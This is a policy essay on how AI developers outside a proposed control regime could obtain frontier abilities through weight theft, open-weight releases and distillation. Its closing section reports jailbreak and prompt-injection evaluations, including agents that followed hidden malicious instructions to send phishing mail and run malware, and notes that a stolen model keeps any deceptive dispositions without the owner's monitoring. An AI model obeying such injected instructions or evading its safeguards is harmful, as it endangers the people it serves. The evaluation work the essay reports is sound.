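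Level 2+, which Google added to RAND's scale, includes extra precautions against insiders and well-funded attackers who don't work for a state. Google accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that is very good at hacking. But it thinks higher security is probably not worth the harm to innovation, because society could respond to a theft with automated defences. That argument is more convincing for hacking than for research ability, which a thief could use without launching an attack that others could defend against.

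These are recommendations for the whole industry and don't show what level Google has reached, though Google says its security may commonly exceed them. Google can also decide that a lower level is adequate, for instance because it matches the security of other models with similar abilities. If every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one could set the standard for all of them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, welcomes level 2+ but criticises the framework for relying on the company's internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

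The leading developers' actual security levels are not public, according to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI. RAND's fifth level remains a plan. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to specify it in detail, has 43 requirements and a target date of 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff, because developers have to plan those years ahead.

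Developers could protect some models sooner if they accepted severe restrictions. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, proven technology is already enough to build such centres. But they would have limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. A regime that kept its strongest models for a few approved users could accept these restrictions more easily than a company that serves millions of customers.

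### Leaks and thefts so far

RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted a copy online for anyone to download. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of a Mistral model.

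In both leaks, the developer had given the weights to people outside the company and somebody passed them on, so no break-in was involved. The leading closed developers share their weights far less freely, so these cases are weak evidence of how well those developers' defences would hold. They do show that a leak is irreversible, because Meta couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded.

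The best-documented theft from a leading developer involved secrets other than model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

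The documents covered the hardware and software Google uses to train large AI models in its data centres, and included chip blueprints, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Neither account mentions model weights. Unlike a copy of the weights, information like this would help an excluded developer build the equipment to train its own models.

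In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding had intended to benefit the Chinese government or had known that he would. The trade-secret counts stand, and Ding is appealing (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October, the United States imposed sanctions on his company, a Chinese investment firm and three related entities.

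As a result, the case is useful as evidence of how easily an insider can take documents, but it is no longer good evidence of theft by a state. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet Ding kept copying documents for almost a year at one of the world's most experienced technology companies.

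Outsiders have also gained unauthorised access to a restricted model without taking its weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform in April 2026 to obtain a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and said nobody had reached the weights. Even so, someone with two weeks of access could in principle collect outputs for distillation from a model that isn't on sale.

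American officials sometimes accuse Chinese developers of theft in terms that could suggest stolen weights. Vice President Vance said in Paris in 2025 that authoritarian regimes "have stolen and used AI", a remark that Anthropic quotes in its position on open-weight models. The quoted passage does not identify any stolen weights. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of stealing American technology, by which he meant distillation.

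The lack of a confirmed theft by a state is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the great majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet so it could use the same access again. The victim might not know, or might prefer not to tell its customers and investors.

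Several Chinese companies were still going to great trouble in 2026 to collect Claude's answers and reconstruct its hidden reasoning. They wouldn't need to if they had Claude's current weights, which would give them the full reasoning at once. So it is unlikely that a state has stolen recent Claude weights and shared them with those companies, though a government might hold such weights for its own agencies.

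### How AI's hacking ability changes the odds

RAND wrote its study before AI models were very good at hacking. The study classes attackers by their money, skilled people and time, and AI can partly replace all of these. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic was less concerned about AI discovering new software flaws on a large scale than about AI helping attackers work faster, against more of a target's systems and with fewer resources, at every stage of an operation. The attackers in its cases had used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the stronger Fable and Mythos.

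Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall hacking abilities of any model it had released. With a model like these, a criminal group might manage some operations that RAND thought in 2024 only states could carry out, and a state could carry out many more operations without lowering their quality. A developer that met level 3 when RAND published its scale could therefore be less secure today, even if its defenses haven't changed.

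Defenders benefit from the same abilities. A developer can have its newest model look for weaknesses in its own systems before any outsider has access to a model that good. Under a consolidation regime, outsiders would have older or weaker models than the supervised project, so this advantage could last longer than it does now. But the project would still have to fix the weaknesses the model found, including those in equipment and software from its suppliers. Better software also does little to stop an employee who has legitimate access and wants to help the thief.

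A successful theft would remove much of the defender's advantage. The thief would have the same model, without safeguards, and could use it to try to steal the next one.

Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect. It says that attackers are improving faster than defences, and that developers are spreading their models over more data centres, run by providers whose security varies. It also argues that blocking distillation makes theft more attractive, because outsiders who can no longer get a model's abilities through an API have more reason to steal the weights. If so, a regime that cut off outsiders' access to its models would also have to protect the weights against more motivated attackers.

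### Who could both steal a model and use it

The attackers most likely to succeed also have the most to gain. A rival state advanced in both hacking and AI could carry out the operations at the top of RAND's scale, and it has the chips to run thousands of agents and the engineers to develop the model further. It could share the weights with its companies, although each additional user would make the theft more likely to be discovered.

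A state that had signed the treaty but ran a covert programme would be just as skilled at breaking in, but would have to hide its chips. Stealing a model makes hiding them much easier. By the estimate above, 10,000 agents would draw about as much power as 2,300 American homes. Inspectors looking for unexplained electricity use could miss that more easily than a data centre large enough to train a frontier model.

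Companies outside the regime would probably need help from a government or an insider to steal weights. They would struggle to sell a stolen model openly, since its owner might recognise it from its answers. They could hide the theft better by training a new model on the stolen model's outputs and selling the new one.

An illegal private group would struggle to break into a developer at RAND's security level 3, unless better hacking models improve its chances. But if an insider or a careless thief posted the weights online, as happened with LLaMA, the group could run the model, as could anyone else with sixteen suitable chips. A state that stole the weights would probably try to prevent their publication, because that would also give the model to its rivals.

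A consolidation regime would also reduce the number of targets. Suppose each frontier developer independently has a 2% chance per year of having its weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft in ten years is then 64% with five developers and 18% with a single project. However, attackers who now have five targets would all concentrate on that project, and its models might be more valuable than any one company's are today. If that raised its yearly risk to 10%, the chance of a theft in ten years would be 65%, about the same as with five developers.

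## Building on openly released models

Excluded developers can download openly released weights instead of stealing them. In November 2026, Moonshot put its strongest model on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Downloading the model is legal because Moonshot's licence lets others change it and sell the result. The download also doesn't require an account with a closed developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI, so those companies can't block it.

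Downloading an open model saves a developer all of the pre-training, which distilling a closed model does not. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. That is nearly six times the limit on training runs in MIRI's draft treaty. A developer who starts from K2.5 also avoids the experiments and data collection that came before that run.

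Licences set some conditions on the use of open models. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes the one for Kimi K3. A company that sells access to models as a service must make a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open also covers the model's outputs, so developers can't be sure they may train other models on them. These terms could cost a large company money, but a group operating illegally would ignore them.

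An open-weight release also provides less than an open-source one. In *Open Language Models* (2026), Lambert reserves the term "open source" for releases that include the training data and code, such as Olmo. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the recipe for its training data. Developers can run and alter such models, but they can't repeat the training that produced them.

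### What developers do with the weights

The cheapest way to build on an open model is to fine-tune it on worked examples, as DeepSeek did when it trained Alibaba's Qwen models on examples generated by R1. Developers can also continue pre-training the model on text from one field, which adds knowledge that a few thousand examples can't. They can run reinforcement learning on the model, or use its outputs to train a different one.

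Cursor, the American company behind the Composer coding models, combined the first three. It chose Kimi K2.5 as its base after testing several candidates, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token. Cursor continued the model's pre-training on a large collection of text, mostly code, and then briefly fine-tuned it on coding tasks. Finally, Cursor ran reinforcement learning in a copy of its own product, where the model searched projects, edited files and ran commands.

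Cursor tested the effect of the extra pre-training on a smaller Qwen model. It gave three copies different amounts of pre-training, then the same reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better after pre-training earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on Composer 2 raised both its average score and its best result over several attempts, so the model seems to have learned to solve new problems as well as becoming more reliable on those it could already sometimes solve.

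Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of Composer 2's training compute came from the Kimi base, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Epoch AI's figure for the base implies that Cursor's own share would be about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Composer 2.5, released in May, used the same base, but Cursor's training made up 85% of the total, according to *Model Drop* (2026), or about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the same calculation. Starting from K2.5 thus saved Cursor a quarter of the compute for the first model and 15% for the second, so a free base model matters less when a developer wants to add more training.

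Harvey, a San Francisco legal software company backed by OpenAI, spent much less. It built its Tenet model by running reinforcement learning on Kimi K3 with about 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months, according to ZenML's *Post-Training Open-Weight Models for Long-Horizon Legal Agent Tasks*. That comes to roughly 220,000 chip-hours, or $1.1 million if each chip rents for $5 an hour. Fireworks AI, which helped with the training, reports that Tenet completed nearly twice as many tasks as the original K3 on a benchmark of long legal work. Each task cost $5.92, compared with $5.62 for K3.

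Harvey also says that Tenet beats Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks, according to iFeng's *OpenAI投资的美国AI公司转用中国开源模型* (2026). But the improvement was uneven. In *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, an article from China's state news agency, Wu (2026) puts the gain at only about 20% for drafting, reviewing and negotiating contracts.

Wu also describes how Thinking Machines, an American company, used Kimi K2.5 as a teacher. The company pre-trained its own open model, Inkling, but used K2.5 and other open models to generate examples for the first round of fine-tuning.

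Developers who build on an open model don't have to write all the software for it themselves. On the day Kimi K3's weights came out, LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced free programs for running the model and training it with reinforcement learning. Someone who stole a closed model with an unusual design would have to write similar software in secret.

### The strongest open models in late 2026

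Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi scored 337 on 3 December, compared with 368 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, scored 323.

Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with its main rivals on DeepSWE, a widely used programming benchmark, and on tasks from Amazon's businesses that it had kept out of Ergo's training data.

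| Model | Maker | DeepSWE, % | Amazon's held-out tasks, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 69.5 | 44.3 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines, United States | 67.3 | 51.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 59.1 | 39.4 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, United States | 56.6 | 28.1 |
| Beam | Reflection, United States | 42.0 | 26.4 |
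| *Closed:* Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, United States | 71.3 | 85.3 |
| *Closed:* GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, United States | 71.2 | 80.8 |
| *Closed:* GPT-5.5 | OpenAI, United States | 69.2 | 55.3 |

This comparison omits DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which Lambert places near Muse Spark Open. Most of the American entries are new. Lambert wrote in October that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one.

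### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It measured this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it took the best open model then available and counted back to the most recent date when the world's best model was not significantly better.

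To decide what counted as significant, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. This is a generous standard. If Epoch AI had required the open model to have the higher score on the index itself, the average lag would have been six months.

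The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's previous estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and around 7 points. Open models may have fallen slightly further behind, but five months is a short period, and the lag depends heavily on when companies release models. It drops when a strong open model appears, then grows by a day each day until someone releases a better one. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 a month later. The same method gives 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for R1 in 2025 and 175 for Ergo, with no clear trend.

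The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking and about seven for working out furniture assembly from photographs. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for hacking, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Mozilla calculated a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of task a model can complete.

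Benchmarks probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI notes that they tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. In Amazon's results, for example, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Claude Opus 5.5 by almost 7 points on DeepSWE but trailed it by almost 27 on the held-out tasks. Amazon had an interest in a test on which its Ergo model came first among open models, but Ergo also lost 23 points relative to Opus, so bias against rivals can't be the whole explanation. Even on the held-out tasks, K3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released a little over six months before K3.1 Pro's weights came out. This suggests K3.1 Pro is less than a full generation behind.

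These comparisons also leave out models that closed developers haven't released. A regime would care how far outsiders trail its project's best model, and that lag could be much longer.

### From a closed model to anyone

If one company distils a closed model and publishes the result, other developers can get some of the closed model's abilities without contacting its owner. Moonshot's models may be the clearest example, but only part of the chain from the closed model to those other developers is public.

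| Step | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A company collects a closed model's outputs | Moonshot and Claude | Alleged by Anthropic, with counts but no underlying records |
| It trains a model on them | Kimi K2.5, K3 or K3.1 Pro | Alleged; nobody has shown how much Claude's outputs contributed |
| It publishes the weights | All three models | Documented |
| Others build on the release | Composer 2, Tenet, Inkling | Documented by the developers or their partners |

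The dates make it uncertain which models the exchanges affected. Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026, and Anthropic published its first count of Moonshot's exchanges in February without dating them, so they may have come too late to affect K2.5. The later count, of 23 million exchanges from May to July, overlaps with the final months of work on K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more post-training compute, so the exchanges could have contributed to that model too. If Anthropic is right, Harvey may have built Tenet partly on abilities that came from Claude, although it downloaded K3 legally. The American companies in the table had no part in the alleged distillation.

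Closing Moonshot's accounts would interrupt any distillation but would not affect weights it had already published. If one developer distills a model successfully and releases the weights, every other developer can build on them. Those developers also get whatever the maker developed independently, including the pre-training, so building on open models would still be a route to the frontier even if every accusation of distillation were false.

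It can be hard to tell from outside which model a product was built on. Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi K2.5, and confirmed that it had used the model only after a developer spotted the name in the product's replies. Cursor had permission, since Willison quotes Kimi's developer, Moonshot, calling the arrangement an authorised commercial partnership. An excluded developer trying to hide which model it had used would probably remove the name.

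### What would happen to future releases

A regime that began today could not recall the models people have already downloaded. How much that matters depends on whether the frontier keeps moving. While a halt lasted, the gap in ability between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best models on sale would stay the same. Under a consolidation regime whose project kept advancing, the gap would keep widening unless outsiders improved the model. To keep up, most outsiders would need somebody else to keep paying for pre-training and publishing the results.

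The publishers might join the regime. Amazon, Meta, Thinking Machines and Reflection are American, so a regime led by the United States would cover them from the start. If China joined, it would also cover Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Mistral would then be the only maker in Amazon's comparison outside the regime, and only if France stayed out.

Publishers could also close their models without a treaty. Epoch AI points out that companies often change course. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but Meta then moved toward closed ones before publishing Muse Spark Open in October 2026. Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after R1's success, while Alibaba has leaned toward closed releases.

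Commercial need explains some of this openness. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, argues that publishing the weights let K3 spread on other companies' machines. Moonshot's licence lets it charge the largest of these hosts. A developer with plenty of chips would have less reason to give its models away, and it would earn less from doing so if its largest hosts were in countries that banned its models.

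The third possibility is that publishers stay outside, keep publishing and fall behind. Epoch AI says many of them have about a tenth of the leaders' compute, and warns that leading companies could widen the gap by using their best models to speed up research. Outsiders could make up some of the difference by training old base models for longer, as Moonshot did with K3 and Cursor did with K2.5. But an old base model doesn't give developers everything they want, and Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

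If all publishing stopped, an excluded developer would eventually have to pre-train a new model. Fully open projects such as Olmo show how to do this, but their models are far weaker than Kimi. The leading open releases don't include the data recipes that would help most.

### What a small group and a large company could do

The 16 unmonitored H100s that MIRI's draft treaty would allow don't have enough memory to hold the best open model. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro each have 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, either model needs 1.4 terabytes, and the 16 chips have 1.28. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page in Dell's catalogue lists one suitable server, built around B300 chips. With eight B300s, it would have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough for K3, but would count as about 18 H100s, just over the limit.

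An illegal group could run Ergo instead. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, so at one byte each it would leave enough memory for about 18 agents that need 10 gigabytes each. Such a group could do serious damage without training any model. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

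The group could also fine-tune smaller models on a few thousand examples, but anything more ambitious would take too long. Sixteen H100s running at a quarter of their peak speed perform about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP a year. They would need more than three years to match the chip time used for Tenet and about 140 years to repeat Cursor's own training for Composer 2.

If it trained as efficiently as Cursor, a company with 10,000 H100s could repeat Cursor's training in under three months. It could also serve customers and use an open model as a teacher for its own. If open releases stopped, it could pre-train a replacement for K2.5 in about four weeks of chip time, once it had the data and expertise. The small group would have to rely on the models it had already downloaded.

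## Whether copies can catch or pass the frontier, and how safe they are

A regime can tolerate some copying if the copies arrive late enough. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) entirely by itself. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In mid-August, a little over four months after the announcement, Z.ai unveiled GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with comparable skill at building exploits. Four months gave defenders a useful head start, but it would be too short for a regime that wanted a lead of years.

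### Why copiers might only follow

A student model trained only to imitate its teacher has the lowest training loss when it matches the teacher exactly, so improving on the teacher would increase its loss.

Copiers also have to wait for access. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February. Fable 5, which scaling01 rates about equally strong, went on general sale on 9 June, 15 weeks later. If a copier then spent two months collecting outputs and one month training and testing, its model would appear about six and a half months after Anthropic first had one like it. Meanwhile, Anthropic's researchers would have been using the original to help build its successor. The wait is shorter for models that a company releases as soon as they are ready.

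### How a copier could go further

Developers can keep training a model after distillation. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, argued in June 2026 that distillation mostly gives a model a good start and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards any solution that works, even one the teacher model would have missed, so the teacher's ability no longer limits the student's.

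The teacher's examples help most at the beginning, because a model learns nothing from a task it never solves. A model with a 0.1% success rate has a 6% chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts. If a teacher's examples raise the success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 96%. Millidge adds that a developer without a teacher can still get started by having the model make many attempts and fine-tuning it on the successful ones, although this uses more compute.

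After that, developers have to solve the main difficulties themselves: creating varied practice tasks, writing tests the model can't cheat on, and building software that can train on attempts from a slightly outdated version of the model. Millidge therefore expects Chinese companies to lose little if American ones cut them off. The Chinese companies could pay experts to write examples, as American developers already do, which the essay calls distilling from humans. This might take time, since Xu's group heard in 2026 that Chinese data vendors were unreliable. Zyphra distils from other models, so Millidge knows the practice at first hand but also has some interest in defending it.

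The argument applies best to programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. For work that needs judgement, another model usually scores the answer. If that model is also the teacher, the student may learn errors that the teacher fails to detect.

A student can also learn from several teachers. Suppose one teacher scores 90 in programming and 60 in science, and another scores 60 in programming and 90 in science. A student that keeps 90% of the better teacher's score in each subject gets 81 in both. Its average is higher than either teacher's 75, but it still trails the better teacher in each subject.

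Finally, a copier can use the compute it saved to go further. Suppose a leader needs 100 units of compute to reach today's frontier and a copier needs 25. A copier with 40 units would catch up and have 15 left. But it would then have no stronger model to copy, so those 15 units would produce only as much progress as they would for anyone else. A leader with another 100 units would go much further. To pass the frontier in all fields, a copier therefore needs either nearly as much compute as the leader or a leader that stops advancing. It can pass the frontier in a single field with far less compute, as Harvey says it did with its legal model.

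### How far behind followers have stayed

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, has come from the United States since at least 2023. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. On the same index, the best open-weight models, not all of them Chinese, trailed by an average of four months in early 2026.

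The gap in points has varied widely. SCSP estimated from Epoch AI's chart that it was roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 in November 2025. A later comparison put Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158, a gap of 5 points.

In its own tests, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) likened that model to GPT-5.2. The table compares these results with scaling01's estimate for Kimi K3, which is based on a preliminary score on Epoch AI's index.

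| Chinese model | Closest American models | Lag | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 months | scaling01 |

The numbers fall from row to row, but three models from three companies are too few to establish a trend, and the last estimate uses a different method. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* put K3 at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and added that each month now represents more progress than before. Later forecasts were less favourable to China. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag might grow to as much as nine months because of chip restrictions and a crackdown on distillation.

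Kimi K3's measured lag also depends heavily on the choice of test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited its win over Fable 5 in a web design test. On the Artificial Analysis index, which heavily weights agents and short programming problems, scaling01 calculated a lag of only about a month and a half. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish. CAISI's estimate of eight months is more believable because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included private ones.

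All of these backward-looking lags measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. The relevant figure for a regime is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability. The blogger scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score 161 on Epoch AI's index, 5.5 points above K3's preliminary score. Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 points a year, so it would need nearly five months to gain 5.5 more. Mythos Preview was already more than three months old when K3 came out, so the total lag is about eight months. scaling01's own trend lines gave 8.6 months for Moonshot, 8.8 for Z.ai and 11 for Chinese models as a group, all longer than the backward-looking figures.

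Followers can catch up much sooner in a single skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found that K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target in 41 exploit-building tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

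GLM-5.3 closed most of the gap in exploit building a month later. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On 100 other tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 never succeeded. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the committee that had investigated DeepSeek concluded in a joint report that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). UK AISI had also found that open-weight models' lag in hacking shrank from 6–10 months for those released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months for GLM-5.2.

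### Why the lag can't measure the effect of copying

Many followers have about a tenth of the leaders' compute, and the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. If ability depended only on compute, these followers would be about 17 months behind (log 10 ÷ log 5 = 1.43 years). A seven-month lag corresponds to a 2.6-fold difference in compute, so by this rough calculation they make up a factor of about four by other means. The factor would be smaller if the calculation allowed for better training methods, because each month of lag would then represent more progress.

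Copying could account for all of this factor or a small part. Followers also learn from publications and researchers who change jobs. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores alone can't separate Chinese developers' own progress from gains through distillation.

scaling01 looked for the moment when large-scale distillation began, and found that Chinese companies had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since between August and October 2025. That would fit distillation. But the blogger also lists other explanations: followers know which direction to take, developers can easily train for the skills the index tests, and the comparison picks out the two fastest Chinese companies. American companies may also have been holding back their strongest models, which would make the gap look smaller than it was.

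The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so much worse at hacking than at other tasks. This is plausible because Claude blocks many hacking requests, so a developer distilling it would get few hacking examples to train on. But a model whose developer simply didn't train it to hack would show the same weakness. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is also evidence against the theory, since it is very good at building exploits even though Anthropic accuses Z.ai of distillation too.

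### Moving, halted, withheld and stolen frontiers

Whether a copier can catch up depends on what the leaders do as well as on its own resources.

| Case | Where the copier ends up | Compute it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The frontier keeps moving | Behind | About five times more each year to keep the same lag |
| A regime halts the frontier | Level, and then possibly ahead | Around 10²⁶ FLOP for the final run, plus experiments |
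| Leaders withhold their best models | Behind overall, but possibly level in some skills | Nearly the full cost of any skill it can't copy |
| A thief takes the newest model | Level at once, then behind unless the owner stops | Almost none for training, but many chips to run the model |

**The frontier keeps moving.** This is the present situation, and the record since 2023 suggests that followers can stay within a certain distance of the leaders but not overtake them. Even that is expensive, because a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute has to expand its compute as fast as they do or find larger efficiency gains every year.

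If a regime halts the frontier, the followers' lag stops protecting the regime, because their target no longer moves. By scaling01's projections, Chinese companies would match the halted models in roughly nine to 11 months. They might take longer, because the trend behind those projections comes from years when they could keep learning from newer American models.

If copying cut the compute needed to train a model like Grok 4 to a fifth, the final training run would take 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 13,000 H100s running for a year at a quarter of their peak speed. A group with 16 of these chips would need about 800 years. Followers may need even less compute. By Epoch AI's figures, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking used about a sixteenth of GPT-5's compute and scored only 5 points lower. However, it came out three months later, and the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

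Once an outsider has caught up with the frontier, it could take the lead through its own reinforcement learning and experiments if it has enough chips. It would have to pay the full cost of that work, but during a halt nobody else would be advancing. A halt therefore needs some way to stop outsiders from training, whether or not they caught up by copying.

**Leaders withhold their best models.** Copiers could then distil only weaker ones, and their lag behind the best model would include the time it stays private as well as the time it takes to copy. The performance gap can be large in general programming. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%.

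Within months, Z.ai nearly matched Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits, even though Anthropic had withheld the model. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil it, so Z.ai probably relied on distilling weaker models and on its own training. Other developers can therefore reach the same ability as a private model even when they can't copy it.

**A thief who takes the newest model** catches up with its owner immediately. Both sides can then use the same model for research, so the one with more chips and better training methods, usually the owner, should pull ahead. The thief might gain a little by skipping safety tests, which scaling01 guesses could add a month to American companies' schedules. It could take a lasting lead only if it could do more research than the owner, or if the owner stopped. Theft is therefore most dangerous to a regime that has halted its own work, because the thief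 would catch up on the first day instead of after nine months.

### What a copy inherits

A stolen model starts with the same dispositions as the original because it has the same weights. If the original deceives its users in certain situations, so will the copy. The owner may have discovered this in testing and built monitoring to catch it, but the stolen weights include neither the test results nor the monitoring. The thief also chooses what the model works on and can retrain it to obey different people, which may remove good behaviour that the owner trained into it.

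A distilled model is a new system whose dispositions come from its own base model, its developer's choices and, to some degree, the teacher's text. Chinese models illustrate how strong the developer's influence can be, because they show two patterns that they could not have learned from Claude or GPT. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

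Safeguards also seem to depend on the developer. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals.

| Model | Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | NIST | Openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak | Complied with 94%, compared with 8% for American models |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 30 malicious hacking requests, with and without a jailbreak | Refused most |
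| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 10 tasks of building an exploit | Refused none |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Building exploits and attacking a simulated network | Safeguards did not stop it |
| GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues | Simple ways around its safeguards, in simulated attacks | Succeeded 64–100% of the time; none worked on safeguarded Claude models |

Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. In a simulated environment, they sent phishing emails and ran malware. None of the publicly known attacks of this kind succeeded against GLM-5.2. It also answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, though much more often than American ones. These differences suggest that a follower can build better safeguards if it chooses to.

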